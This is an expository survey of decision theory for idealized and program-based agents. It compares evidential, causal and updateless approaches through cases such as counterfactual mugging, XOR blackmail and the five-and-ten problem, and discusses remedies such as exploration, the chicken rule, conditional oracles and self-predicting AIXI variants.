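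Programs that can read each other's code sometimes don't need to estimate how similar they are. Altair describes a program by Moshe Tennenholtz that cooperates if and only if its opponent has the same source code. A single extra space in the opponent's code could make it defect. Vladimir Slepnev showed in 2010 that a program can instead search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Given enough time, two such programs will cooperate even if their code differs. But Slepnev's program also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, even though defecting would be worth more, so it doesn't quite follow the theory.

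Neither method works if the code is hidden. In the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant imagined two people who each write a program to play a prisoner's dilemma, with neither program able to see the other's code. If the programs follow the procedure, they might well cooperate, because each would treat its own output as evidence about the other's. But people who would defect themselves have a reason to add an exception that makes their program defect. A program can check its own code for the exception, but to judge whether the other program has it, it needs beliefs about how its own author decided whether to add it and whether the other author reasons the same way.

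## When the algorithm's input is unknown or already observed

So far, the algorithm A has run without further input. Most agents observe something before they choose, so their algorithm takes the observation as an input. The statement A(o) = X means that A outputs X when its input is o, whether or not o occurs. Christiano's warning about messiness concerned algorithms like this, in which a fact can affect an agent's decision without reaching its beliefs, as the robots' preferences did. But learning a fact can also lead an agent to choose worse than it would have chosen before.

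In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, Christiano contrasted conditioning on "I make decision X in the current situation" with conditioning on "I make decision X after receiving inputs Z". He thought EDT needed the second wording to agree with CDT. But that wording leaves open whether the agent takes the inputs as given or only considers what it would do if it received them.

### The act, the observation, the output and the policy

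Counterfactual mugging, the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, shows how much this can matter. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

Suppose that the predictor is always right, and that the agent can also throw away $100 after tails, which gains it nothing. Before it deliberates, the agent thinks it is as likely as not to pay after heads, and independently as likely as not to pay after tails. It could evaluate paying in four ways:

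| What the agent conditions on | Pay | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| The act alone | $2,400 | $2,500 |
| The act and the observation "heads" | −$100 | $0 |
| A(heads) = X | $4,925 | −$25 |
| The best policy with that output after heads | $4,950 | $0 |

In the first row, the agent ignores how the coin landed. Paying is no evidence about the coin, and paying after tails is no evidence of what the agent would have done after heads, so paying just costs $100. In the second row, the agent knows that the coin landed heads and that it can't get the $10,000. In the third, it considers what follows if its algorithm pays after heads. Half the time the coin lands heads and the agent loses $100. Otherwise the coin lands tails and the predictor rewards it.

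The last row differs from the third by $25 because A(heads) = X doesn't specify what the agent does after tails. A policy does, and the best one keeps the money after tails. The difference is small here, but it can decide the outcome when an agent's outputs have to be coordinated. Suppose two copies of an agent, one in a red room and one in a blue room, each press a left or a right button, and they win $10 only if they press different ones. A copy that considers only A(red) may find "left" and "right" equally good, and so may the other copy with A(blue). If they break the tie in the same way, they win nothing. If they instead choose a policy before taking the color into account, both can choose "left in red, right in blue". *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes this ability to coordinate as the difference between Dai's original theory and a later version, UDT 1.1.

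An agent that chooses outputs or policies still responds to what it sees. It acts on A(heads) after seeing heads and on A(tails) after seeing tails. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that in FDT, an observation changes which output the agent considers but not the probabilities it uses to evaluate that output.

The expected utility of an output has two parts, one for the case in which o occurs and one for the case in which it doesn't:

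E[U | A(o) = x] = P(o | A(o) = x) × E[U | o, A(o) = x] + P(not o | A(o) = x) × E[U | not o, A(o) = x]

An agent that has updated on o uses only the factor E[U | o, A(o) = x]. Updating can change its choice only if the output is evidence about whether o occurs, or about what happens when o doesn't occur. In counterfactual mugging, the output is evidence about what happens after tails.

In most everyday choices, an updateless agent acts just like one that updates. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, a program must give the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores higher the more accurate its probabilities are. The best policy is to give the share of red balls among those left. If the first ball is red, the program's next answer is 4/9. An agent using Bayes' rule would give the same answer, although Dai's program never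 revises a probability.

### Garrabrant's problem

To use the formula, an agent needs probabilities for statements like A(o) = x. *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant, 2017) considers an agent that has probabilities only for observations, acts and outcomes. The agent wants to condition on doing a *given* o without updating on o. The usual definition of conditional probability doesn't apply, because doing a *given* o isn't an ordinary event that either happens or doesn't.

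The obvious substitute is the material conditional "if o, then a". It is true whenever o is false, so it rules out only the case where o occurs and the agent does something other than a. Conditioning on it therefore makes o less probable, most of all when a is an act the agent hardly ever performs.

Suppose that a homeowner gives a 10% probability to hearing a flood siren tonight, and thinks she would leave the house 90% of the time if she heard one. The outcome has a value of −100 if there is a siren and she leaves, −200 if there is a siren and she stays, and 0 if there is no siren. Conditioning on "If there is a siren, I leave" lowers the probability of a siren to 9.1%, which gives a value of −9.1. Conditioning on "If there is a siren, I stay" rules out most of the cases with a siren and lowers its probability to 1.1%, which gives a value of −2.2. By this reasoning, she should stay if there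 is a siren, even though leaving would be better for her, because she thinks she is unlikely to stay.

Garrabrant uses a simpler example with two observations and two acts, in which all four combinations are equally probable:

| | At first | Given "if o₁, then a₁" | With Garrabrant's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ and a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o₁ and a₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| o₂ and a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
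| o₂ and a₂ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The plain conditional lowers the probability of o₁ from 1/2 to 1/3. Leaving it at 1/2 seems more natural, since the agent is only choosing what to do after o₁.

Garrabrant's method is to look for new probabilities Q that make a certain given o and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old probabilities P. He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

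D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

This is an average over the possibilities i, weighted by their probabilities in P. Swapping P and Q changes the weights and can change the answer. Any Q that meets the condition must divide the probability of o among the acts differently than P does. In D(Q‖P), this difference is weighted by Q(o), so making o less probable can bring Q closer to P, and the result for o₁ is 1/3 again. In D(P‖Q), the difference is weighted by P(o), which is fixed, so changing the probability of o does not bring Q closer to P. Garrabrant therefore uses D(P‖Q). Because this is infinite when Q rules out something that P allows, he lets Q(a | o) approach 1 and takes the limit.

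With this method, the probability of a siren stays at 10%. Leaving is worth −10 and staying −20, so the homeowner leaves.

But the method holds fixed both the probability of o and everything that happens without o, whichever act the agent considers, so the agent ranks its acts exactly as if it had updated on o. In counterfactual mugging, the agent values paying at $2,425 and keeping the money at $2,475, so it doesn't pay. Garrabrant recognized a related problem in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an agent using his method believes that it can never change the probability of what it sees.

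He suggests treating the copy in the predictor's head as a second instance of the agent and conditioning on what both instances do. In counterfactual mugging, this restores the values of $4,925 and −$25. But he says the agent then has to know in advance where all its copies are. An agent that conditions on A(o) = x doesn't need to know this, but it needs beliefs about what else depends on A(o), which may be just as hard to get.

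### XOR blackmail

In counterfactual mugging, the output is evidence about what happens when o doesn't occur. In XOR blackmail, it is evidence about whether o occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and writes her a letter. According to the letter, exactly one of these statements is true:

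1. The house has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 when she gets the letter.
2. The house has termites, and she won't pay.

The predictor never makes a mistake, and it sends the letter only if this claim is true. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky calls the case the *termite dilemma* and objects that it isn't blackmail in the usual sense.

Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites. Compare 100 owners who would pay if they got the letter with 100 who would refuse:

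| | The one house with termites | The other 99 houses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | No letter, costs $1,000,000 | Letter, costs $1,000 each | $10,990 |
| Owners who would refuse | Letter, costs $1,000,000 | No letter, costs nothing | $10,000 |

Paying doesn't save any houses. It only changes who gets a letter, at an average cost of $990 per owner. But once an owner has updated on the letter, she expects to have no termites and lose $1,000 if she pays, and to have termites and lose $1,000,000 if she refuses. An EDT agent therefore pays, and a predictor that knows this can collect $99,000 from every hundred EDT owners.

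### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

In the smoking lesion case, an EDT agent could avoid the problem by learning enough about itself, but self-knowledge doesn't help the owner who gets the letter about termites. Suppose she knows her beliefs, her desires and the exact probability r that she will pay when she gets a letter. If r is 0.1%, she gives termites a probability of 91% when the letter comes. But once she has the letter, she pays only if there are no termites, so paying would still be excellent news. The same is true for any r between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky and Soares add that requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because she still prefers to pay when she knows that she will.

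Self-knowledge stops an act from being evidence of a lesion because the lesion influences the act through things the agent can learn about. Termites, however, don't influence whether the owner pays. The letter is a common effect of the termites and her predicted response, and learning about a common effect can make its causes evidence about each other, as tiredness did in the hospital example. Knowing why she is inclined to pay doesn't remove this evidence, because the predictor foresaw the payment itself.

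In the usual version, the letter is about what the owner will actually do. The result would be different if the predictor could foresee only her disposition and not her slips. If she knew she was disposed to refuse, she would infer from the letter that she had termites, and paying by accident would cost her another $1,000. If she knew she was disposed to pay, she would infer that she had none, and could save $1,000 by refusing. Either way, she would prefer to refuse.

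Conditioning on the output of her algorithm doesn't help either if she has already updated on the letter. Suppose that before the letter arrives, she thinks she is as likely to be a payer as a refuser:

| What the owner conditions on | Pay | Refuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter and the act | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| The letter and A(letter) = X | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
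| The act alone | −$1,000 | −$19,800 | Pay |
| A(letter) = X alone | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | Refuse |

To reach the better policy, she has to both condition on her output for the letter and use the probabilities she had before it came. The third row shows that using those earlier probabilities isn't enough by itself. Only people who get a letter ever pay, so conditioning on the act of paying still implies that she got one.

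A causal agent refuses to pay without any of this, because paying doesn't affect the termites. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski writes that for some time he considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. He changed his mind because updateless EDT also refuses, and he thought agents should be updateless anyway.

### Inputs that never reach the agent's beliefs

An updateless agent avoids the trouble with the letter by using the probabilities it had before it saw the letter. As Demski noted, this doesn't help his robots, which never observed their preferences. Both types of robot observe the same things, so a robot's only policies are to smoke and to abstain, and choosing to smoke is still evidence that it is a smoke-lover.

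One could try to treat the preferences themselves as an input, u, so that a policy could assign smoking to the smoke-lovers and abstaining to the others. Both types would approve of what this policy has them do. But a robot would have to choose the policy without using either type's preferences, or it would again be judging one type's outcomes by the other's utilities. The robots' designer could choose such a policy for them, but a robot that already has one set of preferences, and can't tell which, can't easily choose it for itself. Christiano's word "messy" seems right here, because u is an input to the same calculation that is supposed to choose what to do for each u.

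Policy choice works better for the doctor who reacts to something she can't identify in her frail patients. Because of that reaction, EDT implied that she should withhold a useful treatment. Suppose that before a patient arrives, she instead chooses a rule for all patients of that kind. 30% of them will die if she treats them all, and 40% if she treats none. Her choice of a rule can't be evidence about a patient who hasn't yet influenced her, so she decides to treat them all. If she keeps to the rule, treating a patient is no longer a sign of frailty, and she has no reason to regret the rule when the patient comes in.

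The doctor succeeds because the hidden influence begins after she has chosen her policy. The robots' preferences are there from the start. If the smoker was born with her lesion, it could have influenced any policy she ever chose.

Schwarz suggests that an FDT agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem" instead of supposing that a mathematical function has a different output. The homeowner can use this supposition before she gets a letter, since being the kind of person who pays is no evidence about termites. But the suggestion runs into the same limit with the smoker, because being the kind of person who smokes is evidence of the lesion.

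### The price of ignoring what one knows

An updateless agent sometimes has to accept a sure loss for the sake of possibilities that it knows didn't happen. Paying the $100 in counterfactual mugging is a mild example. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harsher one, in which a blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim sends $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. It would hurt the blackmailer too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

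Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying always costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, and so does an EDT agent that chooses by policy. Both refuse even after receiving the threat, when they know that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the secret will come out. They then lose $1,000,000 by following a policy that is better by $100 on average. Both would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

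Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent that refuses. Of every 10,000 such agents, 9,991 never hear from the blackmailer. The other nine already know they are the exceptions, and can reasonably ask why that average should matter to them. If an agent cares only about what will happen to it from now on, it's hard to see what it gains in return for the million it loses.

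The main argument for refusing to update anyway is about consistency over time. An EDT agent that could bind itself before the coin toss and the prediction would agree to pay in counterfactual mugging, but it refuses once it sees heads. LessWrong's article on updateless decision theory compares such reversals to a person planning in the evening to get up early and then snoozing the alarm. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sleeper has learned nothing new overnight, while the agent has learned how the coin landed. But the agent had already considered what to do after heads when it chose its policy, and had decided to pay.

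Schwarz doubts that one should take a hypothetical choice between plans so seriously. The agent has to choose an act now, and it might have faced worse options if it really had been able to choose a whole plan. On this view, an agent may regret that it couldn't bind itself earlier and still be right to act on what it knows. This is a reasonable defense of updating, but an evidential theorist who accepts it has to pay the termite predictor, even though she would have paid up to $990 beforehand to make sure she refused.

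In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski considered a compromise in which an agent updates on what it sees but allows that it may be in the predictor's simulation. He was discussing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but the idea also works for XOR blackmail. Suppose the predictor forecasts the owner's response by running a copy of her and showing it the letter. The copy sees a letter whether or not the house has termites. If the owner can't tell whether she is the copy, and learns only that at least one of them has seen a letter, she learns nothing about termites. Their probability stays at 1%, so she refuses to pay. This works only if the predictor runs a copy that she can't rule out being. If it predicts her response without one, she still pays the $1,000.

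Updateless choice also requires a fixed set of prior probabilities, and Demski thinks it is unclear where these should come from when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose that counterfactual mugging depends on whether some huge number is prime instead of on a coin. An agent that has done the calculation would have to choose as if the answer were still open. But its beliefs about mathematics change as it thinks. It has to fix its prior before it learns the answer, but late enough to have worked out how its choices affect things, and there may be no natural point at which to do this. Demski tried to build a suitable prior for mathematical reasoning and came to believe that the approach would probably fail. The same difficulty arises for statements like A(o) = X, because an agent that thinks long enough about its own code may work out its output before it has finished choosing.

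## Conditioning on an output the algorithm will not give

An agent that works out its output before it has finished choosing has a problem even without lesions or predictors. Suppose the smoker is a deterministic program that has deduced from its own code that it will output "smoke". It then gives A() = "abstain" a probability of zero, and the probability of cancer given that output is

P(cancer | A() = "abstain") = P(cancer and A() = "abstain") / P(A() = "abstain") = 0/0

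Since 0/0 has no value, neither does E[U | A() = "abstain"], and the agent has nothing to compare smoking with.

EDT and CDT agree for an agent that knows all the inputs to its decision, as long as it gives every option a nonzero probability. But those inputs determine what a deterministic agent will do, so if it knows them and can work out the result, it gives every other option a probability of zero. Christiano (2018) admitted in *EDT vs CDT 2* that his previous defense of EDT had left out an important argument for CDT, namely that EDT can require an agent to condition on something impossible.

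Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including truths about what a program outputs. Real agents don't know every logical truth, but some choices are so easy that an agent could hardly fail to predict what it will choose.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it cares only about money. It could reason as follows:

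1. It is certain that it will take the $5.
2. Taking the $10 therefore has a probability of zero, and the rules of probability allow E[U | $10] to be anything. Say that the agent uses $0.
3. $5 is more than $0, so the agent takes the $5.
4. Its certainty in step 1 was correct, and it never finds out what it would have received for taking the $10.

This agent starts out certain that it will take the $5. An agent that reasons by proof can end up in the same position without assuming anything about its choice. Suppose it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if A() = 5 then U = x, and if A() = 10 then U = y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if A() = 5 then U = 5, and if A() = 10 then U = 0".

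1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent's search would reach.
2. The agent would then take the $5, since 5 is greater than 0.
3. The first half of S would be true because taking the $5 pays $5. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.
4. So if S has such a proof, S is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this.
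5. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S.
6. S therefore has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent correctly proves "if A() = 10 then U = 0", but it mistakes this for information about what it would get by taking the $10. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

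Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that gets its probabilities from a logical inductor, a kind of simulated market in which traders bet on mathematical statements. A trader with most of the money bets that the $10 will turn out badly, on the condition that the agent takes it. These bets lower the estimated value of the $10, so the agent takes the $5 and the bets are called off. A trader who is wrong normally goes broke, but this one keeps its money and can make the same bets next time.

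A reader suggested adding traders who would keep the market's probability for each act above some minimum. This doesn't help, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10.

### Exploration

The obvious remedy is to have the agent explore by taking each option at random 1% of the time. Demski used exploration in his theorem to ensure that every conditional probability was defined. In the five-and-ten problem, exploration also gives the agent evidence. The agent sometimes takes the $10, sees that it gets $10, and starts taking it on purpose. It still takes the $5 once in a hundred times, so it eventually averages $9.95.

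Losing five cents does little harm, but random choices can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, some of them dangerous. Exploring less often reduces the danger but leaves the agent with less evidence. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that an agent's conditional estimates may be nonsensical for an act it almost certainly won't perform.

Exploration also has a problem that more data wouldn't solve. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* changes the example so that the agent also gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose the reward is $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent will take the $5:

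| The agent's usual choice | Total if it takes $5 | Total if it takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 gets $104. When it explores by taking the $10 instead, it gets $109, because the predictor didn't expect this. It learns that taking the $10 is better and switches, after which it usually gets $11.

A random act is no evidence about what the predictor expected, and it would be no evidence of a lesion either. So if an agent performs an act only when exploring, EDT will give that act about the same value as CDT does. That helps in the smoking lesion case, but here it costs the agent $93.

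### Acts that suggest a malfunction

An unlikely act can also be evidence that something has gone wrong, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares's agent took $1 instead of $100 to avoid a check-up. Soares and Fallenstein had already raised this objection to EDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). Their agent would take the best option only if cosmic rays struck it, and would then pay a lot to have itself reset.

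In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that a cosmic ray makes the agent take the option it didn't choose once in a million times, and that the agent then needs a reset that costs $20. If the agent always chooses the $5, it takes the $10 only when a ray has hit it. Its payoff conditional on taking the $10 is therefore $10 − $20 = −$10, so it keeps choosing the $5.

This time, every probability is defined and correct. The agent would be damaged if it took the $10, but only because it never chooses the $10 on purpose. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT's real problem is how it conditions on acts, not division by zero. Conditioning on an act also brings in whatever might make the agent perform it, which may have nothing to do with what would happen if the agent chose it. In this report's terms, the cosmic ray is a hidden input.

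Deliberate exploration works well against cosmic rays. If the agent takes the $10 at random 1% of the time, a ray is responsible for only about one in 10,000 of the cases where it takes the $10. The expected cost of a reset is then a fifth of a cent, and the agent learns to take the $10. Conditioning on the output of the agent's calculation also works if the ray strikes after the calculation has finished. But a ray could strike earlier, and an agent that already knows its output would again have to divide by zero. Soares and Fallenstein raise this worry about any method that conditions on A() = π, where π is a policy that the algorithm won't in fact choose.

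### Limits and conditional oracles

An agent could avoid the losses from exploration by only imagining that it explores. If it took the $10 with a probability of 1%, taking it would be worth $10. The same is true at 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, so the agent can use $10 as the value when the probability is zero, and it then takes the $10 every time.

But the result depends on which slips the agent imagines. If cosmic rays cause all the slips, taking the $10 has an expected value of −$10, no matter how rare the slips are. If rays cause half and exploration causes the other half, the expected value is $0. To get the right answer, the agent has to imagine slips that are unrelated to any damage, and taking a limit doesn't explain why it should.

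Jessica Taylor developed a more careful version of this idea in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. A conditional oracle is an imaginary device that a program can use to check whether the probability of one event given another is above or below some number. Because the agent's choice depends on the oracle's answers, those answers have to be correct for an agent that is using the oracle. If the condition has probability zero, any answer would count as correct, so a careless definition would still allow the agent to take the $5.

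Taylor therefore requires the oracle's answers to be the limit of accurate answers about situations in which every possible oracle has some chance of occurring. In the five-and-ten problem, this has the following effect:

1. In each of these nearby situations, the agent takes each option with some positive probability.
2. The conditional values are therefore defined, and the $10 has the higher one.
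3. An accurate oracle reports this, and an agent that follows its answer takes the $10.
4. This is true in every nearby situation, so it is also true in the limit.

Taylor proved that such an oracle exists and that the agent always takes the $10 with it. She compared the method to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which requires a player's strategy to make sense even if players occasionally make mistakes. Taking the $5 fails this test because an agent with even the slightest chance of taking the $10 can tell what doing so is worth.

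She later found that the method could fail with three options, which she had handled by splitting the agent into two parts. The first part either accepts a payoff of 0 or hands control to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The second part may settle on 1/2 because it expects that, if it chooses 1, the first part will choose 0. Suppose that in a nearby situation the second part chooses 1 in only 100 cases out of a million, and the first part slips and chooses 0 in 60 of those. Choosing 1 is then worth 0.4, which is less than 1/2. The probability of each kind of slip goes to zero in the limit, but the method still wrongly recommends 1/2. Van Fraassen's prisoners had the same problem, because their slips were rare but tended to happen together.

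### Keeping the choice open

Another remedy is to stop the agent from learning its choice too early. Agents that reason by proof can do this by following the "chicken rule". If such an agent proves that it won't perform some act, it immediately performs that act.

Suppose an agent with this rule could prove that it would get $0 if it took the $10. It can easily prove that it would get $10 if it took the $10, and the two statements together imply that it won't take the $10. If it has searched far enough to prove this, the rule makes it take the $10, so it has proved something false. A sound proof system can't prove anything false, so there is no such proof to mislead the agent.

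Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that picks whichever policy has the best provable outcome, and apply it to a program that always outputs "Low". It's easy to prove that the program won't output "Medium". Anything follows from a false assumption, so the procedure can also prove that "Medium" would lead to the best possible outcome, even though "High" would be better. The procedure is protected from this mistake when it evaluates itself. If it proved that it would never choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof.

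In the discussion of Taylor's post, a reader asked whether the chicken rule would remove every misleading statement of this kind, and got no firm answer. The rule also doesn't work with her oracles, because if an agent performs an act exactly when an oracle gives it a probability of zero, any answer the oracle gives is wrong.

The chicken rule keeps the agent from knowing its choice, whereas Jeffrey's ratifiability requires the agent to know it. *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* points out that an agent that knows its choice can't also have well-defined probabilities conditional on the other strategies it might have chosen.

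It may be enough for the agent to know its inclination and leave the choice itself open. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a gambler with two slot machines. Hidden factors influence both which machine he feels like playing and how well each one pays. Under its counterfactual decision criterion, he takes his inclination as given and compares his chances of winning if he follows it and if he doesn't. When he feels drawn to one machine, the other pays out 50% of the time under one hidden condition and 40% under the other. He should switch if his preferred machine pays out less often, and he doesn't need to know what the hidden factors are. His inclination works as a tickle, and both choices remain possible. To learn the odds by playing, though, he sometimes has to go against his inclination.

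### What CDT needs

CDT can evaluate taking the $10 even if the agent is certain that it won't, because the do-operator never divides by the probability of the act. But CDT needs a causal model that covers acts the agent never performs. Here, the model must include the rule that the agent gets whatever it takes. An agent that always takes the $5 would have the same experience if the rule were instead that the $10 turns into nothing when taken. A causal agent that believed this second rule would also take the $5 forever.

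An evidential theorist can use the same information. She can treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division, as Vassend allows, and set P(get $10 | take $10) to 1 because she knows how the offer works. This solves the five-and-ten problem. It is less clear how she should handle the lesion case. If she is certain that she will smoke, she has to decide whether abstaining would have been evidence that she was healthy, and neither her other probabilities nor her experience settles this.

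Betting arguments don't settle the question either. *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that one can exploit a CDT agent whose causal expectations differ from its conditional ones. But a bet conditional on an act that never happens is always called off.

Soares and Fallenstein also doubt that CDT's causal model is easy to build. The model represents the act as a single point, while a physical agent consists of many transistors or neurons. Some acts may require more computation than others and cause the agent to overheat, and a model without the transistors could leave out this effect.

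Causal theorists who rely on counterfactuals face a further problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. Given the same past, the agent could have acted differently only if the laws had been different, and Arif Ahmed has used this to argue against CDT. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* replies that the problem is with the standard account of counterfactuals, not with CDT. One repair it suggests is to allow impossible worlds in which the laws hold and the agent still acts differently.

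Functional decision theory requires a stranger supposition, that a piece of mathematics had a different result. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that this requires a theory of conditionals with impossible antecedents, which even defenders of functional decision theory admit they don't have. Intervening on A() = x therefore avoids dividing by zero but still needs this missing theory.

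### Agents that predict themselves

The same difficulty arises in recent work on idealized learning agents. Much of this work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and favors the simpler ones. AIXI treats its own acts as coming from outside the world it predicts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own acts as it predicts everything else. When joint AIXI considers an act, it gives more weight to explanations that made the act probable, so its reasoning is much like EDT's.

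Joint AIXI never divides by zero, because it gives every finite sequence of acts and observations a positive probability, but its predictions can still be poor. Wyeth and Hutter consider a world where each reward, 0 or 1, matches the agent's last act, which is essentially a repeated five-and-ten problem. They prove that for some sequences of acts, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match. An adversary has to choose the sequence, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one like it on its own. If the agent rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1, it learns any deterministic world, whatever the sequence. But this result covers only the consequences of acts the agent performs, so an agent that had stopped taking the $10 could still be wrong about what would happen if it took it.

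Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own strategy and chooses one move at a time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as closer to a causal agent than an evidential one. The original work on Self-AIXI also required it to be "reasonable off-policy", but nobody has shown that any version meets this condition.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, are more optimistic about self-prediction. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, so they can cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, and a group of such agents approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each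 agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. This is an advance in explaining how an evidential agent could learn which others resemble it. But the definition by itself doesn't rule out the agent that always takes the $5, because that agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and it correctly predicts everything that happens.

### How much self-knowledge is too much?

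Nearly complete self-knowledge may not be enough for the tickle defense. It would avoid dividing by zero by leaving each act with at least a small probability, but a rare act can be just as strong evidence of the lesion as a common one.

Suppose the smoker who feels an urge, and gives the lesion a probability of 69%, has examined herself so thoroughly that she is almost certain she will smoke and would abstain only by a slip. If slips are equally common with and without the lesion, smoking remains ten points better, however rarely she slips. Now suppose that people like her slip once in 1,000 times if they have the lesion and once in 100 times if they don't. Abstaining then lowers the probability of the lesion to about 18%. Smoking is worth −55.5 and abstaining −24.7, so EDT recommends abstaining, even though she was almost certain she would smoke. She also can't follow this advice consistently,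 because abstaining on purpose is not a slip.

Making all the slips a thousand times rarer would not change the recommendation. If there were no slips, the evidence would disappear, but the value of abstaining would also be undefined. The smoker can use Jeffrey's rule to reach the causal answer only if she remains slightly uncertain, for reasons unrelated to the lesion, about what she will do.
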